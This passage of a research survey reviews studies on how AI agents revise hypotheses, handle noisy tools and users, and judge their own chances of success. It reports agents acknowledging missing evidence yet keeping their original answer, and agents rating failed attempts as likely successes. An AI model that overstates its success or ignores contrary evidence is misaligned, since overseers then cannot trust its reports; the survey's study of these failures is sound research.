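The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly if someone else had worked out the predictions. Without the predictions, some did little better than guessing between the two faults. Most models always revised a contradicted hypothesis when they saw the predictions next to the result.

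Qwen 3.5 was more accurate with less help, scoring 77% when it had to name the fault unaided but 53% when choosing between two faults. The records therefore contained enough information to identify about three quarters of the faults. Opus 4.6, which had gathered nearly all of this evidence, identified only 58%, both in its own sessions and when it reread the records. However, the test limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so models that reason at length might do better with a higher limit.

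When agents had pushed the truly faulty gene or signal both up and down, 71% of their diagnoses were right, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. They were never right when they hadn't tested the true cause. Testing in both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, but an agent that already suspects the right cause is also more likely to test it thoroughly.

### Noticing a problem and answering as before

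Newer models sometimes write that the evidence is missing but still give the same answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, along with the data needed to answer them. They then edited the data to remove the evidence for the right answer or make it point to another option. In one run, they had deleted the correct answer, the gene PECAM1, from the data. The agent wrote that the gene was not in the dataset but still chose it as "the only option left".

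The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. When the evidence was missing, they said so in 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. This is partly because they had to choose one of the options. Adding an "insufficient data" option cut the credit they received for the original answer by more than half.

When the data pointed to a different option, only 61% of runs followed the reversed evidence and 30% kept the original answer, which a forced choice can't explain. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, although a biologist might also distrust a dataset that contradicts established knowledge. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about specific genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents were therefore able to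 analyse the data, but what they already knew about the genes often outweighed it. Prior knowledge can't have been the obstacle in the simulated organisms, where all the names were invented.

Agents also often leave evidence unused in longer scientific work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains, such as identifying ions in a solution. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the reasoning in a sample of trajectories. In 68% of these, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis it never tested, and in 26% it revised a belief after evidence refuted it.

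The last figure is a share of all trajectories, including any in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis, so it does not mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Unused results were most common in routine workflows (82%), where many results may need no response. But they still occurred in 60% of trajectories on tasks that required the agent to form and test hypotheses.

There is less detailed evidence about the strongest current models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. A model that stops after one attempt has little chance of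 finding evidence against it, so stopping early doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored such evidence.

### Settling too early and never settling

A model can also reach a wrong answer without ever settling on a hypothesis. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two kinds of failure apart using the probabilities models gave each token as they reasoned. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from either the beginning of the reasoning or all of it. If the beginning alone gave better predictions, they called the pattern *committed failure*, in which the model settles on a wrong path early and the later text only adds noise. If the full reasoning gave better predictions, they called it *persistent uncertainty*.

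They found committed failure in 14 of 23 combinations of model and test set, and persistent uncertainty in the other nine. Running a model several times tends to reveal persistent uncertainty because the answers differ, but a committed model may give the same wrong answer each time.

The evidence for two separate patterns is weak, though. In the committed cases, the beginning of the reasoning improved the classifier's score by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for most cases the confidence interval included zero. Thoria and colleagues report that all 14 showed an improvement, as predicted, but they counted a case as committed only if it showed one. They also used single questions, in which the model receives no new evidence, so the results can't show whether an agent would have changed its mind.

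### When it is right to keep a hypothesis

An agent would never finish if it reconsidered everything after each result, and many results are too noisy to justify a change. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results that could not show which of two possible faults was present. Models recognised this in only 30–53% of cases, and otherwise usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the result. When they already had a working hypothesis, they switched to the other one in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. Even when the evidence clearly supported its hypothesis, DeepSeek V3 kept it only 74% of the time.

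In the category games, models that changed hypotheses often could also fail. GPT-5.2-Chat dropped wrong hypotheses but often replaced them with other wrong ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models spent a larger share of their turns in failed games than in successful ones on hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the true rule. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the difference was 27 percentage points. In 92% of its failed games, it also considered at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels.

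An agent might revise its hypotheses more sensibly if it kept a record of them. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a harness that stores each hypothesis with the probability the agent gives it. The agent can change this probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below.

The test of the harness used three questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. GPT-5.5's confidence in one textbook explanation fell from 50% to 14%, while its confidence in another hypothesis rose from 45% to 83%, and that hypothesis became part of the final answer. Weaker models made less use of the harness. On one of the questions, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and reached a decision on all of them. GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left about a third undecided,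 and GPT-4.1 proposed only four.

These results show that a capable model can follow the procedure, but not that doing so leads to better answers, because Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the quality of its final answers with that of an ordinary planning agent's. They found that the planning agent never explicitly updated a belief, but it had no tool for doing so. The agent with the harness set its own probabilities and judged its own evidence, and every hypothesis it rated above 70% at the start ended up as supported. Its initial judgement may have been good, or it may have tested those hypotheses too leniently.

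Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that better harnesses can solve the problem. In their analysis, the choice of harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. But they compared only two general-purpose harnesses, neither of which kept a record of hypotheses. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step guidance helped GPT-4o and six open-weight models discover hidden equations. However, the guided agents also received feedback on whether each hypothesis was correct, so the guidance may not explain all of the improvement.

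The harness from Takahara and Mizoguchi also requires each hypothesis to come with a prediction that the agent can test, which could help. Most models failed to work out such predictions in the study of simulated organisms. Neither study tested whether writing them down in advance leads to more accurate diagnoses.

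## How far do noisy or misleading inputs throw agents off?

An agent can revise its hypotheses sensibly only if the information it receives is somewhat reliable. In practice, users write carelessly or contradict themselves, tools fail, and some of the context is irrelevant to the answer. The harm depends on the kind of problem and how easily the agent can notice it.

### Four kinds of disturbance

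*Rewording* changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user. One formal question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

*Unclear or erratic users* leave things out, contradict themselves or change the subject. In an example from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an airline customer asks how many suitcases a reservation includes. In one altered version, the customer adds that it may be one or three. In another, the customer goes on to ask about meals and aisle seats. In either case, the agent can still find the answer by looking up the reservation.

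*Faulty tool results* disrupt the agent's only source of information about the hidden database. The correct record for this customer shows an economy ticket with one bag. In the disturbed versions, the agent may get an error message, a record without the cabin class, or a record that wrongly shows first class and three bags. An error message is easy to notice, but the wrong record looks just like a correct one.

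*Plausible material without information* looks relevant but can't help answer the question. For example, an agent might be given a panel of market indicators and asked whether a share price will rise over the next ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip.

### Adding noise to existing benchmarks

Wang and colleagues derived their types of noise from logs of real conversations between users and agents. During a test, a language model rewrites the user's messages or the tools' results before the agent sees them. The researchers tuned this model's instructions to reduce a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. The reference agent was a model such as o3. They then used the same instructions to generate noise for every agent.

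They added this noise to tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench; tasks from VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel; and search questions from two datasets. The search questions involve no conversation with a user, so they received only tool noise. The 24 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, and each attempted every task four times.

Noise lowered success by an average of 20.8% in relative terms. Averaging the published scores over all models, some of which ran both with and without reasoning, gives these success rates:

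| Tasks | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| Search questions | 36% | – | 29% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They reason that a model can use general knowledge to repair a muddled sentence but can't guess what a database record contains. The scores support this conclusion mainly on τ²-bench, where tool noise reduced the agents' success by about a third and user noise reduced it by about a ninth. On VitaBench, the two reduced success by almost the same amount.

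Some kinds of tool noise lowered success much more than others. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time without noise and 67% when tool results contained irrelevant details. Its success rate fell to 50% when they contained wrong facts and 35% when tool calls failed.

The detailed results are less reliable than the overall drop. Wang and colleagues report that, of the kinds of user noise, contradictory requests did the most harm and vague ones did little. But in the retail tasks, every listed model did worse with vague requests than with contradictory ones. In one search dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo has exactly the same scores as two much stronger DeepSeek models under every kind of noise, which looks like a copying error.

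Their claim that reasoning models are generally less robust is also doubtful. In the main τ²-bench results, models with reasoning lost about 31% of their success to tool noise, and models without it lost about 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested both ways, lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without. On the search questions, however, reasoning models lost slightly more.

### Why tool faults seemed harmless in another study

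Rabanser and colleagues found almost the reverse. They divided each agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed. They also performed well when data formats changed, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Rewording the task reduced accuracy more for some models, especially on GAIA, although the latest models were somewhat less sensitive to it.

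The choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference, since both studies included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The way they created the faults probably matters more. Rabanser and colleagues introduced a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode, the software around the tool then retries up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that all three fail is:

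0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

The agent therefore sees a fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105). In a run with ten calls, it has about a 19% chance of seeing any fault. About 90% of these faults are plain errors such as timeouts, which a retry may fix. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well agents cope with frequent or hidden faults.

The noise in AgentNoiseBench was deliberately much harsher and included false records that looked genuine. These records can't be the whole explanation, because plain failures did even more damage there. The length of a failure may matter more. A timeout that clears on the next call wastes one step, while Wang and colleagues describe their failures as cutting the agent off from feedback.

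The two studies' findings on user input conflict less than they seem to. In customer service, user noise did limited damage on τ²-bench, and rewording had little effect on most of the strongest models on τ-bench. Rewording had large effects on GAIA, but AgentNoiseBench has no comparable test of user noise on open-ended research.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to rewording may also come from changes in meaning. Rabanser and colleagues filtered GPT-4o's rewrites automatically for formatting and length, so a rewrite that lost a detail could still pass. One version of the Eiffel Tower question names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city to look up. GAIA accepts only exact answers, so a small change in a question can make a correct answer count as wrong.

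### A market panel with no useful information

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether useless but professional-looking data makes models answer questions that nobody can answer in advance. Twelve models each received 40 questions about whether a share would close higher ten trading days later. They could give the client a probability, search the web, or say that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted declining to forecast as the correct choice because the search tool returned only information available up to the day of the question. Giving any forecast was called *commitment*.

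| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for something else | 3.5% |

The models mostly ignored a panel that obviously didn't belong to the question. Aggarwal ran a separate test on 24 events to find out whether the content of a matching panel mattered. Commitment was 24.5% with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. It was 38.3% when six of the indicators came from an earlier date and 36.8% when every number was false, so the data didn't need to be true to raise commitment. The models had no way to detect the false panels because they were internally consistent.

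In a smaller test with seven models, commitment also rose with the number of indicators, from zero with none to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven. The models could read such panels accurately. On related sets of questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather, they made only one mistake in 859 answers to questions that the panel settled, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

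### From belief to action

The panel changed the models' decisions much more than their stated probabilities. Those probabilities were on average 4.7 percentage points away from 50% when models saw only the question, and 7.7 points when they saw the full panel. If an agent acts on its beliefs, such a small change should alter its decision only when the agent was already close to answering.

The models could also recognise that the questions were unanswerable, but they seem not to have used this judgement unless prompted. When Aggarwal told them to judge whether the outcome was predictable before acting, they classed it as unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and then almost never gave a forecast. Overall, this instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

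However, the evidence for a gap between belief and action has two weaknesses, because the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer. The averages with and without the panel come largely from different sets of decisions, and they leave out what a model believed when it declined.

Most of the forecasts were also cautious. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count as commitment, the commitment rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The panel mainly made models willing to offer a weak forecast, such as a 55% chance of a rise, which is a milder failure than confidently predicting the result of a coin flip. Even so, the forecasts did slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 instead of 0.25.

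The effect was also concentrated in a few models. In the test with false panels, Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4% of the time with the short panel, 63% with the full real one and 71% with the false indicators. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern at lower rates. The effect was weak in two others. Three models committed nearly every time whichever panel they saw, and four never committed, although one of those four produced mostly unreadable output.

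A model's susceptibility can also vary with the questions. On the cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions, Haiku never committed with the fullest panel, while Opus committed 86% of the time, so the average of 54% doesn't describe a typical model. Aggarwal acknowledges that the weather questions are a weaker test because their panels included a real forecast that may have had some value.

### How one bad observation spreads

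These were single decisions. In a longer run, a bad observation stays in the context and can affect everything the agent does next. Suppose the airline agent reads the false record and tells the customer that three bags are included. If the customer then asks to add a fourth, the agent may calculate correctly from the wrong allowance and charge for one extra bag when it should charge for three.

By then, the number three appears in the record, in the agent's reply and perhaps in the customer's next message. These all come from one lookup, though they can look like separate pieces of evidence. Only a new check, such as reading the fare rules for that ticket, would give the agent more evidence about whether the record is right.

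The effects of misreading a request can spread in a similar way. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is why rewording requests hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench's customer-service tasks, an agent has only a few valid ways to act on a request, so a slightly different reading often leads to the same tool calls. On GAIA, an agent searching the open web may choose a different search strategy, find different pages and base its later steps on them.

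Wang and colleagues added noise at the beginning, middle or end of runs, and most models did worst when it came in the middle. They suggest that agents are still cautious at the beginning and have few choices left at the end, but tend to accept new information and build on it in the middle.

They also measured how uncertain the models were about their next words. Without noise, uncertainty fell over the course of a run. User noise raised it at the start, while tool noise kept it high from the middle of the run to the end. This persistent uncertainty doesn't fit easily with the idea that agents simply accept bad results, since accepting them should make agents more certain. Agents may accept the false information in some runs and struggle with the conflict in others, which an average would hide. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis is correlational and provides little evidence about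 causes.

Noise also makes runs longer. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 7.1 tool calls per run on retail tasks without noise and 13.9 with it. Some of the extra calls may have been sensible checks, but each could return another faulty result. A longer record of failed steps could also lead to more mistakes, as it did in the adding task, although nobody has shown this for tool noise.

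### Training agents to cope with noise

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning in simulated environments with vague or contradictory users and unreliable tools. The model attempted each task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the runs. Training began without noise, and the researchers increased it only when the success rate in noisy runs came within five percentage points of the rate in clean ones. They compared each run only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean, so that a good noisy run wasn't rated poorly because clean runs were easier.

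Across six types of task, the average success rates of Qwen3-32B were:

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| Same method without noise | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Training with noise | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Training with noise reduced the relative drop in performance caused by noise from about 24% to 15%. It also slightly improved performance on clean tasks, perhaps because the model had more practice at recovering from problems. In the noisy retail tasks, the trained 8B model made 11.4 tool calls per run, down from 13.9, and wrote longer replies.

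Training helped most when it mixed clean and noisy runs. On noisy delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 11.8% of the time with no additional training, 13.3% when every training run contained noise, 16.0% when none did, and 21.5% after the full training, which mixed the two and gradually increased the noise. The gradual increase mattered much less than the mixture, since a constant noise level still gave 20.0%.

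The skill transferred to benchmarks the model had not trained on, but the researchers did not test it on clearly new kinds of noise. Their only noisy test was AgentNoiseBench, which several of them had helped develop and whose noise closely resembled the training noise. Chen and colleagues note that real disturbances can be more complex, occur in combination and change over time.

Aggarwal instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to recognise when evidence can't settle a question. The 540 training examples were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable examples included a detailed but useless panel. These were paired with similar examples in which the panel did contain the answer, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

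After training, the model gave no forecasts on the 40 share-price questions. But when shown one price comparison, it often tried to search the web instead of declining, although a search could not reveal future prices. The training also carried over to other subjects. Across six training runs, the model declined 62–100% of unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency, 83–100% about sports and 75–100% about weather. It never declined an answerable question in these tests.

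Aggarwal tested whether the model had just learned to decline any question about the future. The test included answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number a covered die shows. The model declined all of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones.

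These abilities did not transfer to a prompt that asked for a decision and a probability but left no room for reasoning. On answerable questions, accuracy fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. The main versions still rarely gave forecasts on unanswerable questions, but they often proposed a pointless web search or declined questions they could have answered. In one run of a variant trained on 516 examples, the model gave forecasts on all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions. The new prompt also used different questions and options, so the lack of room for reasoning may not be the only cause.

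## Do agents know how likely they are to succeed?

An agent that sometimes acts on a false record or a wrong hypothesis can still be useful if it recognises when it has probably failed, because people can then check those runs and trust the rest. For this to work, its confidence has to match its success rate (calibration) and be higher for successes than for failures (discrimination). On hard tasks, agents have been strongly overconfident. Recent models are better calibrated, but not consistently better at identifying their own failures.

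### Why a run is harder to judge than an answer

An agent that gets each of five independent parts of a task right 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time. If it based its confidence on the last part alone, it would still be 90% confident.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues point out that tools add uncertainty through failed calls, noisy data and misuse. Data for calibrating agents are also scarce, because every example requires a complete run and a judgement of its result.

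In the same study, confidence based on the last step's token probabilities had an ECE (the average gap between confidence and success rate) of 0.10 on short factual questions, 0.42 on graduate-level science questions and 0.69 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the agents mostly got wrong. Averaging the token probabilities over all the steps gave almost the same results. Including the earlier steps is therefore not enough if averaging hides the one that went wrong.

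### Estimates before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run it.

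The team collected estimates at several points. Before the attempt, the estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the trajectory so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, called a *patch*. In a separate *adversarial review*, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
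| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after an adversarial review | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Across all models and methods, agents put their chance of success at 70% or higher in 62% of the estimates for failed attempts, but below 30% in only 11% of the estimates for successful ones. Faulty tests can make an agent look overconfident, as they did on τ-bench. But to explain the gaps between estimated and actual success after an ordinary review, the tests would have to reject correct patches on between a third and just over half of all the tasks.

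The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Their AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.51 to 0.58 after an ordinary review. It was slightly higher before the attempt, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the estimating agent had less information then. This difference was not statistically significant for any of the three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance beforehand because the solution depended on a setting whose exact name it didn't know. After seeing a patch that looked reasonable, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

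Confidence usually fell as the attempt went on. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, then returned to 61% when it reviewed the finished patch. The prompt used during the attempt may explain part of this swing, since it asked the agent to look for signs of confusion. The drop was not a useful warning of failure, because Claude's estimates fell slightly more in the attempts that succeeded (by 46 points) than in those that failed (by 38). Only Gemini became better at telling successes from failures during the attempt, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

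### What an adversarial review changes

Asking a reviewer to look for bugs can reveal problems that an ordinary review misses. One patch, which failed, was meant to make a library website include a new book identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

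The adversarial review reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when most attempts fail, lowering every estimate also improves calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for successful and failed patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, so the review only lowered its confidence overall. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two models found some real problems. With so few successes, neither Claude's difference nor Gemini's was statistically significant.

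A statistical correction worked better than the adversarial review for GPT. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed success rate, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01. But it can't improve the ranking of tasks by confidence, and it requires past results from similar tasks. The adversarial review also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

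Even the adversarial estimates were less accurate than always guessing the model's actual success rate. Their Brier scores (mean squared error, so lower is better) were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, compared with 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the constant guess. An agent doesn't have that rate in advance, but an operator with records of similar tasks does.

Favouring their own work does not explain the agents' overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average 74% chance that its own patches were correct and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. GPT's patches were correct more often, so GPT's higher estimates for them were partly justified.

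### Better calibration, but not better discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues found a more encouraging trend when they asked 15 models to rate their own confidence at the end of each run. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, and Claude models did particularly well on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

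An agent's calibration can improve even if it gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task. If it succeeds on half of them, its ECE is 0.40. If a later version succeeds on 80% and still reports 90% every time, its ECE is 0.10, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish successes from failures. This may explain some of the improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found, since newer models succeed more often.

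The same effect may help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 looks well calibrated in one study and very overconfident in the other. The SWE-bench Pro tasks were much harder, and high confidence is less accurate when most attempts fail. Rabanser and colleagues also found that calibration and discrimination were somewhat worse on GAIA's harder questions.

Their discrimination results are uncertain for the best models. A model that succeeds on 80% of the 26 τ-bench tasks fails on only about five, which is too few to measure reliably whether it is less confident when it fails. The newest models in their study date from May 2026, so it is unclear whether later ones are better at recognising their failures.

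### Confidence during a conversation

Before a conversation ends, an agent often needs to know how sure it should be, for example to decide whether to ask another question. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether confidence matches accuracy at every stage of the conversation and whether it rises as useful information arrives.

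In one of their games, the model has to name a city and receives one more clue each turn, such as that the city is in Asia or that it lies inland. Because conversations differ in length, the researchers divide the turn number by the total number of turns. Turn 4 of 8 and turn 5 of 10 are both halfway, so they belong to the same group. The length-normalised error, *InfoECE*, is the average gap over B such groups:

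InfoECE = (1 / B) × Σ_b |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

For the second test, they use *Kendall's τ*, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

τ = (pairs in which confidence rose − pairs in which it fell) ÷ all pairs

If confidence goes from 20% to 40%, then 30%, then 60%, it rises in five of the six pairs of readings and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The four models, small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, were generally poor at stating their confidence. The large Llama model named the right city 19% of the time, and its stated confidence had an InfoECE of 0.66 and a τ of 0.17. The researchers got better results by asking the model whether the clues were enough to show that its answer was the only possible one, and taking the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. This reduced the large Llama model's InfoECE to 0.05 and raised its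 τ to 0.82. The method helped less, or not at all, with some other combinations of model and game.

Neither measure shows whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Confidence also should not rise at every turn, since a new clue may rule out the model's current guess.

A model might also become more confident just because the conversation is longer. To check this, the researchers replaced a real clue with a useless exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes"). When they asked the large Qwen model whether its answer was true, its confidence rose from 52% to 67% after the useless exchange and to 81% after a real clue. Asking whether the clues were sufficient avoided this rise but caused other errors. The large Llama model's confidence fell from 14% to 3% after the useless exchange, even though the exchange was no evidence against its answer, and the large Qwen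 model's confidence fell from 65% to 52% after a real clue.

### How persuasion damages calibration

Users don't always supply useful information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models factual questions and then sent messages meant to persuade them to change their answers. They measured calibration with *ECE@T*, which applies the usual formula to the answers at one turn T:

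ECE@T = Σ_k (n_Tk / n_T) × |accuracy in k − average confidence in k|

Here n_T is the number of answers at turn T, and n_Tk is the number of these in confidence bin k. Calculating the error separately for each turn prevents underconfidence at one turn from cancelling out overconfidence at another. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence at both turns but is right 90% of the time at the first and 70% at the second. With equal numbers of answers at each turn, the combined error is zero, although the model is off by 10 points at both.

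A single persuasive message raised Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 6% to 26% on one set of trivia questions, and by at least 10 points on two others. The model changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but its confidence, based on token probabilities, did not fall to match. In about 24% of the conversations in which its confidence rose, it had just switched away from a correct answer. Averaged over five ways of estimating confidence, calibration error rose by about 10 points for Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, and by 3 points for Gemma 2 9B. All three models are small, and the study did not run a comparable test on frontier models.

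### Betting against their own beliefs

Well-calibrated confidence helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, by having seven models bet on real forecasting questions. They first asked each model how likely an event was. Separately, they gave it $100 and the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

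The right bet depends on the bettor's aim. A bettor who wants the highest expected winnings should stake everything on the side that the market underrates. One whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and who therefore avoids large risks, should bet only a fraction f of their money:

f = (p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

Here p is the bettor's probability for the side the market underrates, and m is the market's probability for that side. If the market gives a fair coin a 25% chance of landing heads, the first bettor should stake $100 on heads and the second about $33. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all got these coin bets exactly right.

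On the forecasting questions, each model bet on the side its own beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in more than half of cases. A model generally chose the same side under both aims, so the bets were not random. With the cautious aim, most models' bets were further from the right amount than if they had never bet.

A model might reasonably revise its estimate after seeing the market's probability, but this shouldn't normally make it switch sides. If it estimated that an event was 70% likely and the market's probability was 40%, it might lower its estimate to 50%. It should then bet less, but still on the event. Some models may instead have bet on whichever outcome they rated more likely. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet against it if the market's probability is 80%, even though the event is likely. The coin toss can't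 reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

Two other experiments found weaker forms of the same gap. When models could use a search tool that always gave correct answers, they tended to search more when they were less confident, but this tendency was moderate overall and almost absent in some models. When a user told them they were wrong, they sometimes gave up answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent here, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open-weight ones.

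Across the seven models, better calibration correlated only weakly with acting consistently (0.17 on average). Pal and colleagues suggest that confidence measurements may miss the beliefs that models act on, or that models may have no single stable belief. Asking the open-weight models to state their confidence at the end of each answer made them react more consistently to users' challenges. This study's models are now old, but Aggarwal's tests with market panels found a similar gap in newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

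### Which remedies apply to frontier models?

The adversarial review is the only one of these remedies that researchers tried on frontier models of the time. Most of the others require reading token probabilities or activations, or changing the model itself, which is difficult or impossible with many closed models.

| Remedy | Models tested | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial review | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | A second agent |
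| Features of the whole trajectory | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B | Token probabilities and past runs with known results |
| Rewards for accurate confidence | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Further training of the model |
| A probe for every turn (MTCal) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Activations and conversations with known results |
| Single-answer scores adapted to runs | GPT-4o mini, MiniMax-M3 and three smaller open-weight models | Token probabilities, a self-review or repeated runs |

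### Using the whole trajectory

The 48 features that Zhang and colleagues compute for each run describe how token probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, how sure the model was at the beginning and end, and how long the run was. A single formula turns them into a confidence score:

C = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w holds a weight for each, and b is a constant. The researchers fit w and b to past runs with known results. With only a few hundred runs available, this simple formula gave more stable results than neural networks. The table compares it with the agents' stated confidence and with a temperature-scaled score from the last step:

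| | Stated confidence | Last step, rescaled | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions: ECE | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Short factual questions: AUROC | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science: ECE | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Graduate-level science: AUROC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: ECE | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

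On the science questions, rescaling the last step produced most of the improvement in calibration, but only the features clearly improved discrimination. On Humanity's Last Exam, the method was almost perfectly calibrated but hardly better at identifying the successes, because it had mainly learned that the agents rarely succeed there.

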